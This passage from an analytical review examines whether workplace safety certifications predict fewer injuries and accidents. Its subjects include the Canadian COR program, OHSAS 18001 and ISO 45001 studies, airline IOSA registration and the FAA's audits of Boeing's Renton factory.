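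Studies of another Canadian program, the Certificate of Recognition (COR), have been more favorable. A firm volunteers for an audit of its safety management system and usually needs 80% to pass. In Alberta, an outside auditor returns every three years and the firm audits itself in between. Certified firms can get back part of their insurance premiums, and some large companies hire only certified contractors.

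*Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (Institute for Work & Health, 2016) reports the first British Columbia study, which compared 5,106 certified firms with 205,000 others. Certified firms had 12% to 17% lower rates of serious injuries that led to time off work, but did not differ in claims for medical care alone. The lead researcher, Christopher McLeod, said the audit was good at identifying safer firms, but that he could not tell whether it had made them safer.

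For Alberta, McLeod's team used matched difference-in-differences, which compares changes at certified firms with changes at similar uncertified firms. For example, if lost-time injuries per 100 workers fell from 4 to 3 at certified firms and from 4 to 3.5 at the comparison firms, the new rates would be 75% and 87.5% of the old ones. Dividing 75% by 87.5% gives a rate ratio of 0.86, or a 14% greater reduction at certified firms.

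McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program*, found the same ratio in Alberta. They matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 others by industry, size, insurance premium rate and year, using data from 2000 to 2015. The 95% confidence interval was 0.83 to 0.88, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio was 0.97 for disabling injuries, which in Alberta also include those that put a worker on modified duties without lost time.

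An earlier report on the same firms, *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018), found that among certified firms, those with lower audit scores had higher injury rates. In British Columbia's construction industry, firms that scored the minimum of 80% had more injuries than those that scored 96% to 100%, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019).

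According to Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'*, six of the 14 parts of the British Columbia audit accounted for most of this difference: hazard assessment and control, training and communication, inspections, investigations and reporting, emergency preparedness, and records and statistics. Hazard control and accident investigation were among the most notable. In a 1989 study of 11 companies that Bigelow and Robson describe, they were also the two subjects that best separated companies with few accidents from those with many. Neither result is conclusive, but together they suggest that these parts of an audit deserve more weight.

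The newest COR study, *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026), matched 346 certified Ontario firms with 310 others between 2009 and 2020. Lost-time injuries fell 28% more at the certified firms (confidence interval 16% to 37%), and "high-impact" injuries fell 20% more (3% to 34%). Injuries without lost time showed no difference. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and they warn that unmeasured selection effects may explain the result in construction.

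### Why the Canadian results differ

The Workwell researchers tested whether audit scores predicted later claims, while the main COR studies tested whether certified firms improved more than uncertified ones. Certified firms could improve more even if scores did not predict differences among them.

The Alberta comparison of scores is more like the Workwell study, but it appears to have matched each year's scores with injuries in the same year. An accident in March could therefore affect the score from an audit in November. The Alberta comparison also covered 9,221 firms, so it could detect much weaker relationships than the Workwell study could. In Ontario, firms with bad Workwell scores may have fixed their problems afterwards, which would also have hidden a relationship between scores and later injuries.

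The COR results could also reflect changes in how firms handle injuries. A certified firm in Alberta gets a larger refund if it keeps its claim costs down, so it has a reason to offer an injured worker light duties instead of time off. If half of all disabling injuries originally involved lost time, a 14% fall in lost-time injuries and a 3% fall in all disabling injuries would mean that injuries with modified duties rose by 8%. More than half of the fall in lost-time injuries would then have come from injuries being handled with modified duties instead.

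McLeod and colleagues point out that some of those injuries may really have been milder. The Alberta results were also better in the last five years of the data, when disabling injuries fell 13% more at certified firms than at the others. In Ontario, injuries without lost time did not increase relative to those at the comparison firms, so there is less sign of such a shift there.

Selection effects are harder to rule out. Before certification, the Alberta firms had about the same lost-time injury rate as the firms they were matched with, so they do not seem to have started out safer. But matching does not account for changes a firm was about to make. Suppose a construction company gets a new owner who replaces the old scaffolding, hires a safety manager and applies for a certificate. Injuries would fall after certification even if the audit had no effect.

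The results by industry are also inconclusive. In forestry and in oil and gas, injury rates fell more at certified firms than at comparison firms in British Columbia but not in Alberta. In transportation, they did so only in Alberta. Some Alberta oil and gas firms could get a different safety certificate, which may have made the comparison firms more like the certified ones.

Ontario has since started a new voluntary program, with different results. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 participating firms for 48 months and found limited evidence of an overall effect. After excluding COVID-19 claims, lost-time injuries fell 19% more at participating manufacturers than at similar firms, but there was no apparent effect in construction, healthcare or small firms.

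Small firms are the only group in which audit results consistently show little relationship with injuries. Alberta has a separate COR audit for firms with up to ten employees, and neither passing it nor scoring well on it was clearly related to injuries. The audit may be too easy, since almost half of these audits gave a score of 100%. Small firms may also lack the staff and expertise to make a formal management system useful, in which case a stricter audit would not help much.

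A much shorter questionnaire has done better than Workwell's 122 items. *IWH eight-item questionnaire may predict future claims rates* (2014) reports that researchers at the Institute for Work & Health asked Ontario workplaces eight questions about how often they carried out certain safety practices, then followed 325 of the firms for three years. Groups of firms with better scores consistently had lower claim rates, even after the researchers adjusted for industry, size and claims in the previous five years. The answers therefore helped predict claims beyond what the firms' past records showed.

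This doesn't prove that eight questions are better than a full audit, since the firms were volunteers and nobody gave both tests to the same firms. But firms couldn't earn a certificate by giving flattering answers to the questionnaire. Auditors could easily ask the same eight questions before every audit and see which result predicts claims better. If the audit adds nothing to the prediction, its value would have to come from the problems it gets firms to fix.

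### Audits for major hazards

Designers of audits for chemical plants tried to rate a plant's management with a number that could be used to calculate accident risk. One such audit, MANAGER, dates from 1986, and its revised version has 114 questions. An average plant gets a factor of 1, the best possible plant would get 0.1 (ten times better than average), and a completely unsafe plant would get 100.

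Bigelow and Robson report that about 30 plants received factors between 0.5 and 8. Plants owned by companies with a good reputation for safety did well, but the auditors may have known about those reputations.

*A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness of Two Technically Similar Major Hazard Sites* (Williams and Hurst, 1992) compared two plants that handled chlorine and sulfur dioxide, using MANAGER. The plants' factors were 0.9 and 1.7, so the researchers predicted that one had about twice the other's risk of a major accident. Accident data that the companies then supplied suggested that one plant was about twice as good as the other at occupational safety.

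The size of the difference matched the prediction well, but a random guess would have had a 50% chance of identifying the safer of the two plants. In addition, the prediction was about major accidents, while the accident data concerned occupational safety.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, developed a later audit, PRIMA, with several partners. It covers eight areas, including how a plant reviews hazards in its design and supervises maintenance. In *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety at Major Hazard Sites*, Hurst and colleagues (1996) used it at six sites in four European countries. As described earlier, this small study found no robust correlation between PRIMA scores and leaks or lost-time injuries.

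The scores did correlate strongly with accidents that employees reported in a survey. The researchers considered these reports their most reliable data, because the six sites defined leaks and lost-time injuries differently. But the survey asked about incidents of any kind in the previous 12 months, and employees filled it in before the auditors came. The correlation therefore links the audit to past incidents, many of which may have had nothing to do with the chemical process.

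Leaks were the most relevant outcome because PRIMA's designers wanted engineers to use the audit result to adjust the standard failure rates in risk calculations. A badly managed plant would get a higher estimated chance of a burst pipe or tank. The six-site study gives no evidence about how large that adjustment should be.

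## Safety, quality and environmental certificates compared with outcomes

Most companies never receive a score from an audit like PRIMA or Workwell, but they can show customers a certificate, usually to an ISO standard. Because so many organizations hold one, researchers can study much larger samples than they can with audit scores.

### What the standards require

ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers the environment, and ISO 45001 covers occupational health and safety. ISO 45001 replaced OHSAS 18001, a standard from 1999, in 2018, but most of the research is about OHSAS 18001. According to Smithers' *ISO 45001 Certification*, the standard requires an organization to identify its hazards, assess and control the risks, and keep monitoring and improving. ISO 14001 requires a similar process for environmental impacts, and ISO 9001 for anything that might stop the organization from meeting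 its customers' requirements. According to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021), auditors return after the first certificate every year for a surveillance audit and every three years for a full one.

None of these standards requires a particular level of performance, as Martin Cottam, chair of the ISO committee for occupational health and safety, points out in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification body LRQA. The bleach plant could have ten injuries per 100 workers and still get its certificate, while a neighbor with two could fail because it has no procedure for reviewing risks. Customers nevertheless treat the certificate as a sign of safety. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) lists Apple, Cisco and Tata Motors among the companies that ask suppliers to get certified.

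### Certified workplaces in the United States

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested OHSAS 18001 by joining certification records to injury records. Cottam reports that, in an earlier version of the study, ten large certification bodies supplied the names, addresses and certification dates of just over 1,300 US workplaces, and the injury data came from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. The survey goes to nearly 230,000 randomly selected workplaces a year, and private employers must answer it by law. Because it reaches only a sample, most certified workplaces probably lacked usable data from both before and after certification. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly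 300.

The researchers first tested whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek a certificate, and found that they were. In the earlier version, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of getting certified within two years, and each additional case involving lost time with 36% lower odds. Three additional cases of injury or illness would therefore correspond to about half the odds.

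The researchers used propensity score matching to estimate the effect of certification. They used each workplace's characteristics to calculate how likely it was to seek certification, then matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek it. They compared the changes in the two groups, as in the Canadian studies of the Certificate of Recognition. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to restricted work or a job transfer by 24%. The earlier version of the paper also included an estimated 19% reduction in cases with time away from work, but its estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise.

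As in Alberta, matching cannot rule out improvements that managers were already planning, so BSI, which sells certification, overstates the result when it says the study could "conclusively prove" the benefit. The injury data also come from employers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that they miss some injuries, partly because the rules are confusing and employees are afraid to report. The true reduction is larger than 20% if certification teaches a company to keep better records, and smaller if it gives managers a reason to keep injuries out of them. Underreporting that stays the same before and after certification would have little effect on the estimate.

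### No further improvement in Denmark

The most serious challenge to the 20% figure is a Danish study published the same year. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) linked a national register of certified workplaces to insurance records of accidents from 2010 to 2018. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 similar ones that did not.

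The adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification. Three years after, their risk was 15% lower, so the difference barely changed. The comparison for all reportable accidents showed no improvement either.

If we treat the before and after estimates as independent, their confidence intervals imply that the change in severe accidents ranges from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 18%. The data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit, such as a 10% fall, but a 20% fall is unlikely.

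Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that safer workplaces may have chosen certification, or that workplaces may have improved while preparing for it. If they improved while preparing, a comparison starting at the certification date would miss part of certification's benefit. But Lo and colleagues report that implementing a management standard usually takes 6 to 18 months, so a gap that already existed two years before certification seems more likely to reflect safer workplaces choosing to certify.

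Both studies found that workplaces that became certified were already safer than similar ones, but they differ on whether certification made them safer. Both are much better designed than most research on the subject, and nothing published about them settles which is right. The results may differ because Danish workplaces had less to gain from certification, or because the American study's matching missed a relevant difference between workplaces.

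### The Spanish survey

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found only a loose relationship between certification and safety. It used a Spanish government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms about accidents over the previous two years, and it counted 1,898 of the firms as certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
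|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, which were more common at certified firms. After adjusting for industry and size, the researchers found slightly fewer minor accidents at certified firms, but their statistical model explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. They took the low figure as a sign that certification mattered little. It is weak evidence of that, because accident rates at small firms over two years depend mostly on chance, so no model could explain much of the variation.

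The high fatality figures may depend on very few deaths. The study averaged each firm's accident rate, so one death at a firm with five employees counted as 200 deaths per 1,000 employees. Five or six such deaths would be enough to produce the certified group's entire average.

The survey also seems to count too many firms as certified. It deliberately included many large firms, which are more likely to have certificates, but even if all the certified firms were among the largest in the sample, the results would imply roughly 34,000 certified firms in Spain. Lo and colleagues give a worldwide total of 56,251 OHSAS 18001 certificates in 2009. Many of the managers probably had some other kind of safety system in mind. Counting their firms as certified would hide part of any real difference between certified and uncertified firms.

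Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also report signs of negative selection, meaning certification was more common where safety was worse. Across 51 industries, the share of certified firms correlated at about 0.62 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents. They suggest that firms in dangerous industries face more pressure to look responsible, and that some adopt the standard mainly for show.

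The Spanish correlation is compatible with the American result because it is across industries, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces. Metalworking is more dangerous than teaching, so a metalworking firm has more reason than a school to want a safety certificate. Among metalworking firms, the safer ones may still be the first to get certified.

Industry may not be the only explanation, however. Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which the firms that sought certification had worse accident rates than those that did not. Some Spanish firms may have sought certification after a period with many accidents, in which case their accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

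### Six Iranian companies and 211 listed ones

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in one Iranian province from 1999 to 2009. It found no overall effect on injury rates, although one certified company improved greatly.

That company's rate fell from 20.3 injuries per 100 employees in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it got its certificate, and averaged about 5 in the following years. Much of the improvement came before certification, and some of it may have come from preparing for the audit. Average rates barely changed at the other two certified companies.

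With only three certified companies, one unusual factory can change the result, and a real 20% reduction would be easy to miss. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some departments underreported injuries, possibly on purpose and especially after certification. The study is evidence that certification does not guarantee safety, but it is weak evidence about the average effect.

Lo and colleagues studied a larger sample, 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets, and reached a favorable conclusion. Compared with similar firms, the certified firms improved their safety between two years before certification and the year of certification. Lo and colleagues measured safety by violations of safety rules per 10,000 employees, not by injuries.

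Violations are a poor substitute, because inspectors can only record them at sites they visit. They were also very rare at these firms, which left little room for improvement. Two years before certification, the average was 0.089 per 10,000 employees, so a firm with 10,000 employees would have had about one violation every 11 years. The researchers could not collect safety data for every listed firm, so they chose the comparison group by industry, size and profitability instead of past safety. A listed company may also have dozens of factories, but it counts as certified even if just one of them has a certificate.

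These differences in design could explain most of the disagreement between the OHSAS 18001 studies. The Spanish survey covered a single point in time, the Iranian study was very small, and Lo and colleagues measured something other than injuries. Of these four studies, only the Danish one is a good reason to reject the American estimate, because it followed many workplaces over time and counted accidents.

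### ISO 45001 so far

More than 370,000 workplaces had ISO 45001 certificates by 2021 (Joo and Baek, 2023, *The consequences of ISO 45001*). Research on whether this newer standard reduces injuries has lagged behind its adoption.

Joo and Baek used a South Korean survey to compare 652 certified factories with 652 others. They matched the factories on number of employees, whether they had a safety department and whether they held an older Korean certificate. Safety representatives at the certified factories gave more favorable answers about management's commitment and workers' participation. The certified factories also averaged 27% fewer injuries, but neither this difference nor the difference in deaths was statistically significant.

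The study relies on a single survey, so it cannot show whether certification made factories safer or safer factories were more likely to get certified. Its injury estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or none. The safety representatives were also judging their own factories, and the difference between the two groups was small. Both rated management's commitment above 4 on average on a five-point scale.

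Inail and Accredia's *L'efficacia delle certificazioni accreditate per i sistemi di gestione per la salute* (2024), a much larger Italian study, found more favorable results. It covers about 26,000 certified firms from 2017 to 2021, when Italian firms were moving from OHSAS 18001 to ISO 45001. Certified firms had 14% to 41% fewer injuries relative to their size, depending on the industry. Certifico's *Dati Inail 7/2024* (2024) reports an average of 22.6% fewer.

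Inail is Italy's public workers' compensation insurer. Accredia accredits the bodies that certify firms, so it has an interest in a good result. Their analysts divided firms into 16,926 groups by region, industry, size and year. When a group had no uncertified firms, they substituted a copy of the certified firms' numbers. This makes the difference in that group zero, which shrinks the overall difference rather than inflating it.

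The bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't account for the firms' injury rates before certification. If firms that were already safer sought certificates, as in the United States and Denmark, that could explain some or all of the gap. The Italian figures support using a certificate to choose a supplier, but they don't show that getting one prevents injuries.

*Enhancing OSH Performance* reports 2.29 recordable injuries per million hours at certified organizations and 10.4 at others, based on the sustainability reports of 100 large organizations. The comparison is weak because the paper shows no adjustment for industry. The certified group might contain more software companies and the other group more builders, which could produce the gap even if ISO 45001 had no effect. The paper also counts 11 deaths in one group and 45 in the other but doesn't give the number of employees in each,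 so the totals can't be interpreted.

Molinaro found better productivity and profitability at 157 listed companies that had announced ISO 45001 certificates, but did not study injuries. The 2026 Ontario study described earlier had a stronger design. It evaluated a provincial program instead of ISO 45001, but one finding may still be relevant. Lost-time injuries, excluding COVID-19 claims, fell 9% more at firms that progressed through the program than at comparison firms. Progressing through a program may matter more than signing up for it, although the firms that persisted may also have been more committed from the start.

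There still seems to be no study of ISO 45001 as good as the American and Danish studies of its predecessor. The two standards are similar enough that the older results are probably the best guide. Cottam hopes the newer standard's extra requirements will make it more effective, but he calls this speculation.

### Quality and environmental certificates

A quality certificate might reduce injuries if workers improvise less when they follow a documented process, or if managers notice dangerous steps when they write the process down. David Levine and Michael Toffel tested this in 2010 with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. According to a summary by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, injury rates declined slightly at companies that adopted ISO 9001. Total injury costs did not decline, so the benefit may have been limited to less expensive injuries.

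The natural outcome to measure for ISO 14001 is pollution, but selection is a problem here too. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study of 3,152 car-parts suppliers in North America that found companies were more likely to get certified if they had to report toxic releases. They also cite their own earlier work on the European Union's environmental management scheme, which found that adoption was six times as intense in industries with worse environmental performance. A simple comparison could therefore make certified factories look more polluting just because factories in polluting industries are more likely to seek certification.

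Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash tried to correct for self-selection in a 2005 study of US facilities, and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than others did. Their correction depends on a statistical model of which facilities choose certification, so the result is less reliable than one from random assignment would be.

### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care program offers a test of what happens when companies promise to manage risks well without outside checks. *Safety Management Systems* (Haight, Yorio and colleagues, 2014) dates the program to 1988. Members of the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, committed to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and process safety. For more than a decade, they largely assessed their own compliance.

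In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They argued that without outside checks or penalties, a company could benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it required.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies, using data from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to the comparison plants. The program began to require outside certification only after this period, so the result counts against self-assessment but cannot show whether outside auditors would have done better. A simple comparison of pollution before and after the requirement would not show this either, because other things in the industry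 also changed during those years.

After adjusting for which companies joined, the same two researchers found that industrial accidents were less likely at members' plants. A program can plausibly have opposite results for pollution and accidents. Much pollution comes from a plant running as intended, and reducing it may require new equipment or a different process. Accidental releases happen when something breaks or someone makes a mistake, which better maintenance and training can prevent.

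### Why these results say little about major accidents

Apart from that study of chemical accidents, nearly all of this research counts ordinary injuries, rule violations or routine emissions, which have the limits described earlier.

The best studies are also far too small to detect a difference in disasters. If each of the roughly 300 certified workplaces in the American study had contributed ten years of data and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster per year, the researchers would have expected three disasters. According to the earlier calculation, 68 are needed to detect a twofold difference reliably. Most of these workplaces also probably had a much lower annual risk than 1 in 1,000.

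The Italian study is larger, but few of its workers worked near a major hazard. Banks and other financial firms accounted for about 480,000 of its 7 million certified employee-years, more than electricity and gas suppliers did. Even if injuries across this group were measured perfectly, we would learn little from them about explosions at refineries.

Researchers could better test whether certificates predict safety in hazardous industries by linking them to records of chemical accidents instead of injuries. The American certification bodies have already shared the names and addresses of certified workplaces, and EPA's accident database covers more than 15,000 facilities. Probably few of the 1,300 certified workplaces are in that database, so a useful study would need certificates from more certification bodies and more countries. It would also need to cover the years before certification,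 to check for a selection effect.

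## Airline safety registration and accident rates

Airlines allow a more direct test than most certified workplaces because researchers can compare audit results with aircraft accidents instead of workers' injuries. The best-known airline audit is the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs the audit, requires its members to pass it, and publishes the accident figures that people use to judge whether it works.

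### How an airline gets on the registry

In May 2026, the IOSA registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of them not IATA members (IATA, 2026). Airlines have commercial reasons to register. For example, *Delving into IOSA* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that United Airlines required registration of every partner that flew in United's colors.

The audit covers an airline's operations and how it manages them. The current manual contains 916 standards. IATA takes most of the audit's requirements from existing international, US and European rules.

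Rosenkrans describes how the process worked in 2011. An airline chose one of eight accredited audit firms, which could also visit before the audit to advise it. The auditors recorded each failure to meet a standard as a finding. To be registered, the airline had to correct its findings and have the auditors verify the corrections within 12 months of the audit. Registration lasted 24 months, and the airline had to pass a new audit before the registration expired.

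Some airlines had no audit findings and others had more than 400. One airline with over 200 findings failed to correct them in time. But IATA published only the names of registered airlines, and each airline controlled who could read its report. Outsiders therefore could not test whether airlines with more findings later had more accidents.

In 2022 IATA began moving to a risk-based audit, partly because regulators wanted to get beyond what IATA (2022) called "box ticking". Auditors used to check every standard at every airline. Now, if aircraft around the world are running off runways more often, auditors examine the related standards in depth. They may check a less important standard less often if the airline has met it several times in a row.

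The new auditors also rate how well an airline's safety systems work in practice, although IATA confirms that an airline with a low rating can still pass. IATA hires these auditors itself, so the airline no longer picks the audit firm. New applicants still get a conventional audit first, according to ARGUS PROS's *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024).

The 229 risk-based audits in 2025 found, on average, twice as many failures as conventional audits, even though they covered fewer standards. Conventional audits may have missed many problems, or risk-based audits may concentrate on areas where problems are more common. In either case, the difference does not show whether risk-based audit results predict accidents better.

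### Accidents at registered and unregistered airlines

IATA counts an event as an accident if someone dies or if an aircraft suffers major structural damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value to repair, whichever is less. Most accidents are therefore much less serious than a crash. The most common type in 2025 was a tailstrike, in which the tail hits the runway.

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) counts 30 accidents at registered airlines in 2025 and 21 at others. Registered airlines made about 30.5 million flights and the others about 8.2 million, so the unregistered airlines had a much higher rate. Earlier figures from IATA (2023) and Security Magazine show a similar gap:

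| Accidents per million flights | Registered | Unregistered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |
| 2021 to 2025 | 0.92 | 2.40 | 2.6 |
| 2005 onward (as of 2023) | 1.40 | 3.49 | 2.5 |

IATA has changed its definition of an accident twice since 2022, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The yearly figures are also affected by chance. The 2025 ratio is based on 30 and 21 accidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.5, which would cover every ratio in the table. The five-year figures are based on roughly 220 accidents, which narrows the interval to between 2.0 and 3.4, so chance cannot explain the gap.

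Deaths are harder to compare. IATA measures fatality risk as roughly the number of flights per million on which everyone on board dies, counting flights on which only some die as fractions. In 2025 it was 0.45 for unregistered airlines and about 0.10 for registered ones. But in 2024 it was 0.00 for unregistered airlines, so nearly all of that year's risk came from registered ones. The average from 2021 to 2025 is more informative, though it still depends on a small number of crashes. It was 0.03 for IATA's members, a quarter of the average for all airlines.

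### What else could explain the gap

Registered airlines are safer in IATA's figures, and its fact sheet concludes that the accident record "demonstrates that the implementation of global standards improves safety". The figures don't establish this, because the airlines may have been safer before they registered, as certified workplaces were in the United States and Denmark. Rosenkrans quotes an executive at an audit firm who had seen many airlines go through a preparatory visit and never come back for the audit.

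IATA has an interest in a favorable result, but it would have trouble faking one, because damaged airliners are hard to hide and it publishes the date, operator and aircraft type of each accident. The bigger problem is that it doesn't adjust for other differences between registered and unregistered airlines.

One such difference is the type of aircraft. From 2021 to 2025, turboprops (propeller planes with turbine engines) had 3.70 accidents per million flights, while jets had 0.98. Unregistered airlines probably use turboprops for a much larger share of their flights than registered airlines do. IATA says that unregistered airlines mainly fly turboprops, but this seems to be an exaggeration, since its own figures imply that turboprops made at most 45% of these airlines' flights in 2025.

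IATA's figures for its members allow a rough correction for aircraft type. Over the five years, non-members had about three times the members' accident rate. Among jets alone, members had 0.78 accidents per million flights, and the published totals imply about 1.6 for non-members, or roughly twice the rate. Aircraft type seems to explain only part of the gap. The comparison is imperfect because some non-members are registered airlines, but including them would tend to make the gap look smaller.

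Accident rates also vary by region. In 2025 African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16. IATA members had lower rates than non-members in six of the eight regions, and higher rates in North Asia and in the rest of Asia and the Pacific. In Africa the rates were 1.60 for members and 22.62 for non-members, and in North America they were 0.99 and 5.54. Some of these regional rates probably depend on one or two accidents, but the overall pattern suggests that geography doesn't fully explain the difference between members and non-members either.

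The published rates do not account for aircraft age. Five of the 15 turboprop accidents in 2025 involved Antonovs, which are decades-old Soviet designs. Age could affect registration as well as safety. A United executive told Rosenkrans's symposium that some partner airlines could not meet the IOSA standards because of the equipment on their aircraft.

No independent study appears to have compared registered and unregistered airlines while adjusting for all of these differences. Researchers could do so with the method used in the Alberta study of certified firms. Registration is a reasonable sign that an airline is safer, but without such a study we don't know how much of the difference in safety the audit causes.

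### Audits of national oversight

An airline's safety also depends on its government, which licenses pilots, approves maintenance and can ground aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, audits how well governments do this. Its auditors use a checklist covering legislation, licensing, airworthiness, accident investigation and other areas, and score how much of it each country has put into effect. The Flight Safety Foundation once reported a global average of 61%.

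Spence (2013) found that countries that comply more with ICAO's standards have fewer deaths in commercial aviation, and that the relationship was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial operations. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, again found a relationship, using negative binomial regression, which suits counts, such as deaths, that vary more than the Poisson distribution allows.

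This is better evidence than a simple comparison, because rich countries can afford both thorough regulators and newer aircraft. But a country with high compliance may also have better airports, less corruption or easier terrain, so the results don't show that raising its score would prevent deaths.

If registered airlines are more often based in countries with strong government oversight, some of their better safety record may be due to that oversight rather than to registration.

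The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own audits of foreign governments. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start flights to the United States, and those already flying there cannot expand their service. Rosenkrans reports that 22 of 102 audited countries had a failing grade at the start of 2011. An FAA official credited the program with bringing more than 100 countries into compliance "because the program has teeth". His account is evidence that audits can change what governments do, but he gave no figures on accidents.

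### Fatal accidents at registered airlines

IATA's accident list does not mark which airlines were registered, but its fatality figures imply about three total losses at registered airlines in 2025. Three crashes on the list match that count: Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board in June; PSA Airlines flight 5342, which collided with a helicopter near Washington, killing 64 on board; and a UPS cargo plane that crashed on takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky.

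These crashes, like disasters at other sites that passed an audit, are only weak evidence against auditing. Registered airlines make about 79% of all flights, so they would probably have some crashes even if the audit improved safety. An airline audit also cannot cover every possible cause of a crash, such as a helicopter in the aircraft's path.

Colgan Air, whose flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people, was on the IOSA registry. Its IOSA audit and a US Department of Defense audit had both found that its internal evaluation program, which was supposed to catch the airline's own mistakes, was ineffective. Colgan completed a plan to correct the IOSA findings in September 2007.

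The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transportation accidents, was concerned that an effective program might have caught problems with pilots' training records. The auditors had therefore identified a relevant weakness 17 months or more before the crash. But the FAA's principal operations inspector for Colgan did not have copies of either audit report, and he described the IOSA findings as minor. Colgan could address the findings well enough to stay on the registry without the inspector checking whether the corrections had worked.

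Accidents can also be hard to assign to an airline. In 2018, an aircraft that Cubana had leased with its crew from Global Air had a fatal crash. Cubana was on the registry and Global Air was not, so IATA counted the crash as unregistered. Such decisions have little effect on the overall accident rate but can greatly change the fatality risk. If a single total loss in 2025 had been counted as registered instead of unregistered, the fatality risk would have fallen from 0.45 to about 0.33 for unregistered airlines and risen from 0.10 to about 0.13 for registered ones.

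### Audits of an aircraft factory

Even a perfect audit of an airline can miss a manufacturing defect. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of a three-month-old Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft, and Alaska Airlines' maintenance played no part in the accident.

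Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that a supplier could replace some faulty rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection after they closed the plug. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug. The instruction on when to create a record was over 50 pages long and listed more cases in which workers didn't need one than in which they did.

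Between October 2022 and September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at the factory and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the parts-removal instruction.

Yet the FAA already knew about the problem. From 2018 to 2023, 16 regulatory compliance issues across Boeing's production lines involved the instruction. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the FAA found seven. Boeing also revised the instruction 11 times in ten years. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time, but workers kept removing parts without the required records.

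The NTSB lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause of the accident. A computer tool rated each factory's risk and chose areas for inspectors to focus on, but the inspectors the NTSB interviewed did not know how it chose them. Boeing's large factories would always get the highest risk rating because of their size, so the rating could not show that one of them was getting worse. The FAA also usually destroyed enforcement records after five years, which made long-running problems harder to see.

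We can't tell whether 16 compliance issues was unusual without the number for Boeing's other instructions. Notably, though, the same problem kept returning after the FAA had accepted a fix. An auditor could have noticed this before the accident by checking whether earlier fixes had worked.

The missing bolts would have been much harder to find than the faulty process behind them, which had left evidence for years. After the accident, the FAA ordered inspections of 171 aircraft of the same model, and inspectors found the bolts in place on all the other door plugs they checked. Checking finished aircraft would therefore probably have missed the defect. Door plugs were also rarely opened. Boeing had records of this for only six aircraft from 2022 to September 2023, while the factory was building at least 30 a month. An auditor who followed 50 randomly chosen aircraft through the factory would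 have had less than a 40% chance of seeing any of these recorded openings.

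## Hospital accreditation and patient deaths

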